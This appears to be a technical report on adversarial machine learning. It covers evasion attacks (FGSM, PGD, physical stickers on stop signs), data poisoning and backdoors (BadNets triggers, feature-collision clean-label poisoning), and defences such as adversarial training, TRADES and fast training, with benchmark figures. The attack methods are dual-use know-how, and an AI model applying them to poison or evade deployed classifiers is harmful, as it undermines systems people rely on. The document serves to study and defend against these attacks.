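# Adversarial training, randomised smoothing, spectral signatures and activation clustering as defences against poisoning and evasion

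## Poisoning, evasion and where a defence can act

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Two of its main subjects are evasion and poisoning. In evasion, an attacker changes an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. In poisoning, the attacker adds, changes or relabels training examples so that the resulting model misbehaves. Both are older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and describes evasion of spam filters from 2004. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes this taxonomy as AI 100-2e2025.

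Researchers developed adversarial training and randomised smoothing mainly against evasion. Spectral signatures and activation clustering are filters that search a training set for poisoned examples.

### A traffic-sign classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The running example here is a small neural network from *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) that sorts 32 × 32 pixel images of US road signs into 16 classes. It has three convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns such as edges, and one fully connected layer, which produces the output. After training on 3,509 images, it classified 98.69% of the validation images correctly. Each pixel has three colour values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the network takes a list of 3,072 numbers and outputs 16 probabilities, one for each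 class.

The loss, written L(f(x), y), measures how far the output f(x) for an image x is from the correct label y. It is often minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. If the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 for an image of a stop sign, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

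The same calculation works with the weights held fixed and the image as the variable. The gradient with respect to the input has 3,072 entries, one for each colour value, and each entry gives how fast the loss changes as that value increases. An attacker who has this gradient knows whether to raise or lower each value to increase the loss.

The filters also rely on an image's representation, which is the vector of activations it produces at a chosen layer, usually the last hidden one. In the road-sign network, the last hidden layer is the third convolutional layer. The output layer does little more than take weighted sums of these activations, so two images with nearly the same representation get nearly the same answer, however different they look to a person.

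### Evasion and the size of a change

The attacker adds a change δ to the image x, so the network receives x + δ. If the change makes the network misclassify the image, x + δ is an adversarial example. The attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong class, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign.

Researchers measure the size of a change with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest single entry in absolute value. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every colour value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps in which digital images usually store brightness, or about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The two norms can rank changes very differently. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74 and an ℓ∞ norm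 of 8/255. Turning only one pixel from black to white gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.73, but an ℓ∞ norm of 1, which is about 32 times larger.

A change of 8/255 is too small to make any single pixel look wrong, but it can do damage because small effects add up. To a first approximation, the loss rises by the sum, over all the values, of each change times its gradient entry. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker does best by moving every value the full 8/255, upwards where the gradient entry is positive and downwards where it is negative. The loss then rises by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, times the average size of a gradient entry. This one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times.

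Attacks on physical objects usually need larger changes, since a camera may not register faint ones. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign. They optimised the pattern over photographs from many distances and angles, plus synthetic variations in brightness and position, so that the same stickers would work in all of them. Their version of the road-sign network misread the sign as the attackers intended in 100% of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The stickers cover a limited region but change it by far more than an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows.

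### Kinds of poisoning

An availability attack degrades the model's performance on all inputs. For example, someone who relabels a large share of the road-sign images at random would ruin the classifier for every sign. Vassilev and colleagues note that such label flipping may require changing a large percentage of the data, and that it can usually be detected with ordinary performance metrics because accuracy collapses.

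A targeted attack changes the predictions on a few chosen inputs, such as images of one stop sign at one junction, and leaves the rest unchanged, so average accuracy barely changes.

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains the attacker's trigger. Gu and colleagues introduced the attack in *BadNets* (2017) and tested it on a network that finds traffic signs in photographs and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto images of stop signs in the training data and labelled those signs as speed-limit signs. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested only the average would have had little reason to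 suspect an attack. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%. The attack also worked on a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck to it. The attacker in this study controlled the whole training process, which is a stronger position than being able only to add images to a data set.

In the network's last convolutional layer, Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was in the image. A filter on representations is meant to detect traces of this kind.

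In clean-label poisoning every manipulated example keeps a label that looks correct. This is a restriction on the attacker, and it can apply to an availability attack, a targeted attack or a backdoor. It defeats a person who checks labels by eye. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, explain one method, feature collision. Suppose the attacker wants a particular stop-sign photograph t to come out as a speed limit. The attacker takes a genuine speed-limit image b and searches for an image x that minimises

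‖r(x) − r(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where r gives an image's representation, ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the poison towards the stop sign in representation space. The second keeps it looking like a speed-limit sign. With enough such images in the training set, the network assigns the region around r(t) to the speed-limit class, and t goes with it. The method suits cases where the victim adapts a publicly available network whose representations the attacker can compute; it becomes brittle when the attacker does not know the victim's architecture and training settings.

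The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The possible goals are availability breakdown, integrity violation (making the model produce the outputs the attacker wants) and privacy compromise, which this report does not cover.

| Attack | Goal | What the attacker must control | NIST identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
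| Evasion | Integrity | Inputs at the time of use | NISTAML.022 |
| Availability poisoning | Availability | Training examples | NISTAML.013 |
| Targeted poisoning | Integrity | Training examples | NISTAML.024 |
| Backdoor poisoning | Integrity | Training examples with their labels, and inputs at the time of use | NISTAML.023 |
| Clean-label poisoning | Availability or integrity | Training examples without their labels | NISTAML.012 |
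| Clean-label backdoor | Integrity | Training examples without their labels, and inputs at the time of use | NISTAML.021 |

Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) criticise the taxonomy's overlapping categories in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute. They group all five poisoning entries in the table under data poisoning. The finer division is still useful for defences, because a filter that finds a backdoor may miss a targeted attack.

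### Threat models and adaptive attackers

A threat model is a description of what the attacker knows, what they can change, and by how much. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could prove the defence wrong.

The strength of an evasion attack is limited by the perturbation budget ε, the largest change that the threat model allows in a stated norm. For poisoning, the limit is the poison fraction, the share of the training set, or of one class, that the attacker controls. This fraction depends heavily on which denominator is used. Thirty-five poisoned images are 1% of the 3,509 road-sign images, but 16% of a class of average size (about 219 images) if they are all in that class.

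A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Evaluations mostly assume a white-box attacker because this permits the strongest attacks. Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not the reverse.

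An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in place. For example, a defender might add a processing step that makes the gradient with respect to the input useless. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, and the road-sign classifier looks robust. But the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who knows about the step can estimate the gradient from the classifier's outputs on many queries, or use a different loss. A poisoner who expects a filter on representations can also adapt, by crafting poisons whose representations resemble those of clean images.

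Athalye and colleagues, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), hold that a credible threat model gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model. Carlini and colleagues assume the attacker fully knows how the defence works, and allow the defender only small secrets that are easy to replace, such as random numbers drawn anew for each input. The principle of limiting what the defender keeps secret comes from cryptography, where the algorithm is public and only the key is secret. It remains the standard. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, classes any test of a fixed perturbation against a fixed defence as non-adaptive, and does not accept it as evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence.

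Another criticism of norm budgets is that real attackers ignore them. Vassilev and colleagues report a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-norm threat models match real threats badly, but argue that a model which fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones. This justifies using small budgets to expose weak defences, but a classifier that passes at 8/255 may still fail against stickers.

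### Measures

Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs changed by a stated set of attacks within the budget. It can overstate the model's robustness, since a stronger attack may exist. Random testing is no substitute for an attack. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a proof that no allowed change alters the answer. It can understate robustness, because an input without a proof may still be safe.

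Suppose a road-sign classifier labels 950 of 1,000 clean test images correctly. It still labels 600 of those correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried at a given budget, and for 450 there is a proof that no attack within that budget can change the correct label. Its clean accuracy is 95%, its robust accuracy is 60% and its certified accuracy is 45%. Its accuracy against a perfect attacker with the same budget is between 45% and 60%.

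Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output. In the example, an untargeted attacker who starts only from correctly classified images succeeds on 350 of 950, or 37%. Counting all 1,000 images would give a different figure, so a reported rate should specify the starting set. Success rates from different threat models are not comparable either, as *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, stresses. The 84.8% for the stickers and the 90.3% for the yellow square do not show that backdoors are the more dangerous attack, because the sticker attacker needed access to a trained model, while the backdoor attacker needed influence over the training.

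Filters need their own measures. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags by mistake. Of the 3,509 road-sign images, 35 are poisoned. If a filter flags 28 of the poisoned images and 174 of the 3,474 clean ones, its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 5%. At these rates, 86% of the images it removes are clean, and seven poisoned images remain. The only way to tell whether seven are enough for the attack is to retrain the model and measure the attack success rate again.

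### The four defences along the pipeline

A classifier's path runs from collecting and labelling data, through training, to deployment. Poisoned data enters at the start of the path and evasion happens at its end. The four defences act at three points along it: the two filters before the final training run, adversarial training during that run, and randomised smoothing at deployment. (NIST also lists mitigations for each attack, which bear on how to choose a defence.)

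The spectral signatures defence filters the collected data after a first round of training and before the final one. It takes the labelled training set and a network trained on it, and flags the examples in each class whose representations lie far out along the direction in which the class varies most. The defender needs the whole training set, access to the hidden activations, and the ability to retrain without the flagged examples.

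Activation clustering also acts before the final training run. It splits the examples in each class into two groups according to the trained network's hidden-layer activations, and flags any group that looks poisoned. The defender needs access to the labelled training set and those activations, and a rule for telling a poisoned group from ordinary variety, such as stop signs photographed at night.

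Adversarial training changes the training process. The defender applies an attack with a stated budget to the labelled images and trains the classifier on the attacked versions with their correct labels, as Madry and colleagues do in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). This makes the classifier harder to evade within that budget. The defender needs control of the training process and enough computing power to attack the model throughout it.

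Randomised smoothing acts at deployment. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs a trained classifier on each copy, and returns the most frequent answer. Where possible, it also returns an ℓ2 radius within which no change to the input can alter that answer. The defender only needs to query the classifier, but in practice the classifier must be accurate on noisy images, which usually requires training it with noise.

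## Adversarial training: the procedure and what it costs

Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the average loss low even when an attacker has changed every image as damagingly as the budget permits. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

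The image x, its correct label y, the change δ and the loss L are as before, and θ stands for all the network's weights. S is the set of changes the threat model allows, such as every δ within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. E is the average over the images the classifier will classify, which the defender estimates from the training set. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimum by finding the weights that keep the average loss low even under those changes.

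If a defender could solve the inner problem exactly and the resulting loss were close to zero on every image, no allowed change to those images could fool the network. In practice, an attack finds a local maximum of the loss and may miss a higher one. Madry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it reached were far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no gradient-based attack would find changes that raised the loss much further. They conceded that isolated higher maxima could exist, so the results are evidence that adversarial training works but do not prove it.

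### One training step

Suppose the batch contains an image of a stop sign and the budget is 8/255, so each colour value may move by up to 8 steps of 1/255. One update then goes as follows.

1. Draw a random starting change, with each of the 3,072 entries somewhere between −8 and 8.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the changed image, and move every colour value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
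3. Pull any entry that has gone past −8 or 8 back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been k moves, then compute the gradient with respect to the weights on the final image, with the label "stop", and update the weights to lower the loss.

The attack in steps 1 to 3 is projected gradient descent (PGD), so named because raising the loss is the same as descending its negative. In symbols, each move is

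x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(f(x′; θ), y)) ),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image and Π is the projection. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 pixel colour images in ten classes, Madry and colleagues used seven moves of size 2. If one colour value starts at +5 and lowering it always raises the loss, it goes to 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7, and the seventh move would take it to −9, which the projection corrects to −8. They drew only one random start per image in each epoch (one pass through the training set), because the next epoch would supply another.

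Step 4 may not make progress on the min-max problem, since changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that if the loss is continuously differentiable and δ is a true maximiser, the weight gradient computed at that δ gives a direction that also lowers the inner maximum. Neither condition holds here, because the networks contain units that are not differentiable everywhere and the attack only approximately maximises the loss. The evidence that step 4 makes progress is again experimental, with the loss on attacked images falling steadily during training.

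### The single-step attack and a linear example

PGD with a single step of full size ε from the unchanged image is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and trained networks on an equal mix of clean loss and FGSM loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples and the adversarially trained one 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Random changes to individual pixels raise the loss about as often as they lower it, so their effects mostly cancel.

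For a linear classifier, the single step solves the inner problem exactly. Take weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and an input x = (1, 0.5, 2), and suppose the classifier outputs "stop" when the score w·x is positive. The score is 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget ε lowers the score most by moving each input value the full ε against the sign of its weight. Each move lowers the score by ε times the absolute weight, so the score falls by ε × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 3.5ε in total.

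With ε = 0.5, the attacked input is (0.5, 1, 1.5) and the score is 0.75, so the label stays the same. With ε = 0.8, the input becomes (0.2, 1.3, 1.2) and the score is −0.3, so the label changes. The label changes once ε exceeds 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71.

With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−score)), and a learning rate of 1, one update by the defender on the input attacked at ε = 0.5 changes the weights to about (2.16, −0.68, 0.98). The clean score rises to 3.78 and the absolute values of the weights now sum to 3.82, so the break-even budget rises to 0.99. One update on the clean input would have raised it only to 0.79. Most of the difference arises because the loss is steeper at the attacked input, so the weights move more than three times as far.

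The worst-case loss for this classifier is log(1 + exp(3.5ε − 2.5)), so adversarial training resembles a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, a common way to keep models simple. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the term 3.5ε sits inside the loss, so it stops mattering once the score is comfortably high, whereas an ordinary penalty keeps pushing the weights down. On MNIST, they found that even a penalty coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer left the network above 5% training error, while adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well.

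In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image moves through the allowed region, so one large step may produce an image that the network still classifies correctly. Adversarial training therefore takes several small steps, which account for most of its computation.

### TRADES: setting a price on robustness

Training on attacked images lowers accuracy on clean ones. The wider of the CIFAR-10 networks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD training. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) proposed TRADES, a method that lets the defender choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness.

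"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" splits robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can make the classifier get wrong, into two parts. Natural error is the share the classifier already gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lies within ε of its decision boundary. Lowering one can raise the other. For example, if inputs are spread evenly along a line and the correct label switches between 0 and 1 every ε, a classifier that follows the labels perfectly has no natural error, but an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring stretch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers 1 is wrong half the time, but its robust error is also only 50% because no attack can change its answer.

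TRADES minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ ∈ S of L(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attacker can move the network's output from its output on the clean image. It does not use the correct label, so a defender can also apply it to unlabelled images. The attack in the second term is PGD, except that it starts from a tiny random change, because at δ = 0 the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

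The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network and ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), and measured robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Each added point of robust accuracy takes away more clean accuracy as the weight rises. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 5. The loss also depends on the task. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, raising the weight over the same range increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point.

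TRADES is based on an upper bound on robust error for two-class problems, and its ten-class version is a heuristic extension. On a larger network, TRADES with a weight of 6 reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the PGD-trained network of Madry and colleagues. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports from earlier research that TRADES can mask gradients under certain training settings, so a PGD attack may somewhat overstate its robustness.

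### What the attack adds to the bill

Ordinary training needs one forward pass, which computes the network's output, and one backward pass, which computes gradients, for each weight update. Each PGD step needs another pair of passes, so training against a k-step attack takes about k + 1 pairs per update. The steps have to run one after another because each starts where the last one ended. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, put the slowdown at 3 to 30 times, depending on the number of steps. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, training with seven steps took 5,418 minutes and ordinary training took 780, a factor of 6.9 compared with the 8 expected from counting passes. TRADES adds a forward pass on the clean image.

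Adversarial training does not by itself add computation when the finished network classifies an image, because the attack runs only during training and the network has the same layers and number of weights as an ordinary one. Classification can still take more computation if the defender needs a larger network. When Madry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every image, although the same networks did not do this under ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, the team made its network's layers ten times wider.

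### "Free" and "fast" adversarial training

The backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights also does most of the computation needed for the gradient with respect to the image. In "free" adversarial training, Shafahi and colleagues therefore take both gradients from one pass and simultaneously update the weights with one and strengthen the attack with the other. Since each pass gives only one attack step, they train on the same batch m times in a row, so that the change to its images builds up over m steps. They then divide the number of epochs by m, which keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training.

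With m = 8, their CIFAR-10 network took 785 minutes to train and reached 46.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% for the network trained with seven-step PGD. Repeating batches more times lowered clean accuracy, from 91.5% at m = 2 to 83.9% at m = 10. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained a network in two days on four graphics processors (GPUs), and it reached 40% accuracy under PGD attack. Earlier ImageNet projects, which trained against targeted attacks, had used 53 and 128 GPUs. The method remains in use, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

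Free training uses the change δ from one batch as the starting point for the next. One justification, which *SORA* (2026) repeats, is that a single change can fool a network on many different images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, doubted this and suspected that any non-zero start would do. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a single step of size ε = 8/255 and varied only the start. Accuracy against a strong PGD attack was 0% when training started from the unchanged image, 42.4% from the previous batch's change, and 44.0% from a random point. The random start did slightly better than the inherited one, which fits their explanation and suggests that inheriting the change has no special advantage.

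Their "fast" method is FGSM from a random start, with a step of 1.25ε and a projection back into the allowed region. It needs two backward passes per update, so an epoch takes as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training. They also borrowed two techniques from competitions to train models quickly. A cyclic learning rate, which rises and then falls back to zero, reduces the number of epochs needed, and half-precision arithmetic shortens each epoch. They measured how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy on one consumer GPU.

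| Method | Epochs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD, original code | 205 | 4,966 |
| Free, original code | 205 | 674 |
| Seven-step PGD with the speed techniques | 10 | 17.5 |
| Free with the speed techniques | 80 | 17.4 |
| Fast | 15 | 6.3 |

Most of the fall in training time from over 80 hours to six minutes came from the speed techniques and a smaller network, which together made seven-step PGD about 280 times faster. Replacing the seven steps with one made training a further 2.8 times faster.

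Fast training achieves good robustness for the time it takes, but it isn't always as effective as PGD training, and a defender with time to spare could do better. To show that the robustness was real, Wong and colleagues verified small MNIST networks exactly at ε = 0.1, and the certified accuracies were 96.8% for the fast method and 96.7% for PGD. But when they trained CIFAR-10 networks for longer, PGD reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while the best fast run reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, fast training took 12 hours and free training took 52. Both reached about 43% robust accuracy, but the fast network's clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower.

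### Catastrophic overfitting

Partway through single-step training, accuracy against multi-step attacks can suddenly drop to nearly zero, while the network still resists the single-step attack used in training. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. It happened when they started the attack from the unchanged image and when they used a step of 2ε. Both choices put most of the attacked images at the edges of the allowed region, so the network learns to resist changes of exactly ε but not smaller ones. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually.

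Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse by saving a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches. Over one interval, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The single-step attack used in training pointed in nearly the same direction as PGD before the interval (cosine 0.82) and in an unrelated direction after it (cosine 0). The training attack had become harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Testing with a weak three-step attack did not reveal the collapse, because it gave a robust accuracy of 86% for a network that ten steps could defeat.

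Pan attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in a direction that barely changes the training loss. Pan measured training loss and robust accuracy along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting value, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy. Gradient descent follows the training loss, so it doesn't pull the weights back. The running average kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout.

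This suggests resetting the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops too far. Pan combined the reset with a loss that encourages the network to give similar outputs on clean and attacked images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. However, the reset fails on plain single-step training, where Pan measured the drift. The drift therefore seems to describe the collapse well but to be only part of its cause.

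Other repairs act before a collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a doctoral thesis, observes that some attacked images already have a lower loss at this stage than they had before the attack. Penalising these abnormal examples prevented collapse in its experiments with almost no overhead. Gradient alignment penalises the network when the gradient at one point differs from the gradient at a neighbouring point, so that a single step remains a good guide to the whole region. Another line of research, which includes *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), treats the collapse as related to backdoors, with the training attack as the trigger. The simplest precaution is to run a multi-step attack on a few images during training and stop when accuracy drops.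 Wong and colleagues used it to keep 38.9% accuracy in a run that would otherwise have ended at 0%.

### Costs in 2025 and 2026

The times above come from different networks, training schedules and hardware, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) retrained more than twenty of the methods under equal conditions, with an 18-layer network, 100 epochs and no outside data. It measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that needs no tuning. Its CIFAR-10 results include the following.

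| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 |
| Fast (random start) | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 1,979 |
| Gradient alignment | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 |
| LIET, a recent single-step method | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 |

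The best single-step methods now come within about half a point of multi-step training in less than half the time. Gradient alignment uses up most of the time saved. Weight averaging adds six points to PGD for about 1% more time, a larger improvement for the added time than most changes to the attack give.

The benchmark understates the risk of collapse because Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images. A run that collapses in epoch 20 is therefore scored on its state before the collapse. This is why FGSM without a random start scores 37.3% even though it reliably collapses. The fast method's score varied by more than five points between its three runs, compared with a few tenths of a point for most other methods, which would fit an early collapse in at least one run.

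Many defenders now only fine-tune a large pretrained model, and the overhead then depends on how much of the model the attack has to pass through. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports 7.3 hours for ordinary fine-tuning of a 300-million-parameter image model on CIFAR-100 and 19.6 hours for robust fine-tuning, both on one GPU. For models that take both images and text, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that one attack step raises the computation to about 1.66 times that of ordinary fine-tuning, though the measured time rose by less.

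The strongest robust classifiers take far more computation to train than any of these. According to Pan and Yao, leading entries on public rankings increasingly train on hundreds of millions of generated images. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) estimates the total computation by multiplying the computation for classifying one image by 27, then by the number of training images. The factor of 27 corresponds to nine pairs of forward and backward passes if a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. Training for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images therefore takes as much computation as classifying 135 million images. One epoch on 200 million generated images is equivalent to classifying 5.4 billion, which is 40 times more, and a larger network increases the total further.

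## Where adversarial training works and where it fails

Adversarial training works best against evasion attacks that use the same norm as the attacks in training and stay within the same budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy against such attacks at fixed budgets, using AutoAttack and any stronger attack that other researchers submit. These were the most robust entries in the spring of 2026; the ImageNet and ℓ2 rows come from the project's list of downloadable models.

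| Data set and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | April 2026 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% | May 2026 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | April 2026 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% | May 2026 |

Networks with ordinary training score 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at these budgets. The 2017 method of Madry and colleagues scores 44.0% on CIFAR-10 in RobustBench, almost 30 points below the current best result.

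The leading entries are larger than the ordinary networks listed beside them, so comparing networks of the same design gives a fairer measure of the clean accuracy lost. On CIFAR-10, a 28-layer network has 94.8% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training on 20 million additional generated images, it has 92.4% clean accuracy and 67.3% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, the 50-layer network that Croce and colleagues use as their baseline has 76.5% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained network of that design has 64.0%, a loss of 12.5 points, and its robust accuracy is only 35.0%.

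*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports a higher ImageNet figure that is not on that list, 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, for a network with a billion weights trained on a billion images.

### How far more computation can take it

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the current CIFAR-10 leader for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which asks why such a small problem remains unsolved. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula for the loss on held-out test images:

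L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow. E is the floor that remains however large they get. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The floor was 0.56 for one of the better image generators and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect generator.

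The formula was a useful guide within the range of the experiments. It implies that a defender with four times the computation should roughly double the size of both the network and the data set. Earlier record holders had used networks that were too large for their data. With the same training computation as the previous leader, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the leader, which had 267 million weights. A larger network trained with 300 million distinct generated images reached the final 73.7%.

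Beyond that range, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. Training their best network took a little over 10^21 operations, so the estimate extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude. It suggests that scaling alone is impractical, but it is not a reliable forecast of the exact amount of computation needed.

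To find out why the curve might level off, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had got wrong. The humans got about 64% of them right on average. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%. The team classed 727 of the images as invalid, because at most one of the four labellers had named the original class and no human had done so with confidence. In 39% of these, most of the humans gave the same wrong answer as the network. A change of 8/255 to a 32 × 32 picture of a horse can apparently stop people from calling it a horse. With the invalid images removed, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5%.

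The match between 90.5% and the predicted plateau is suggestive, but three labellers from one team are a small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than the people. Still, 100% robust accuracy at this budget does seem to be the wrong target, because the original label is no longer correct for some attacked images.

Results since then are consistent with slow growth. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the usual convolutional network with a transformer, which lets every patch of an image influence every other. They report 95.8% clean accuracy and 75.0% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, the latter about 1.3 points above the 2024 leader. Training the same large transformer for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 added 2.8 points. They measured the result themselves, and the April 2026 leaderboard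 does not include it.

### Robust overfitting

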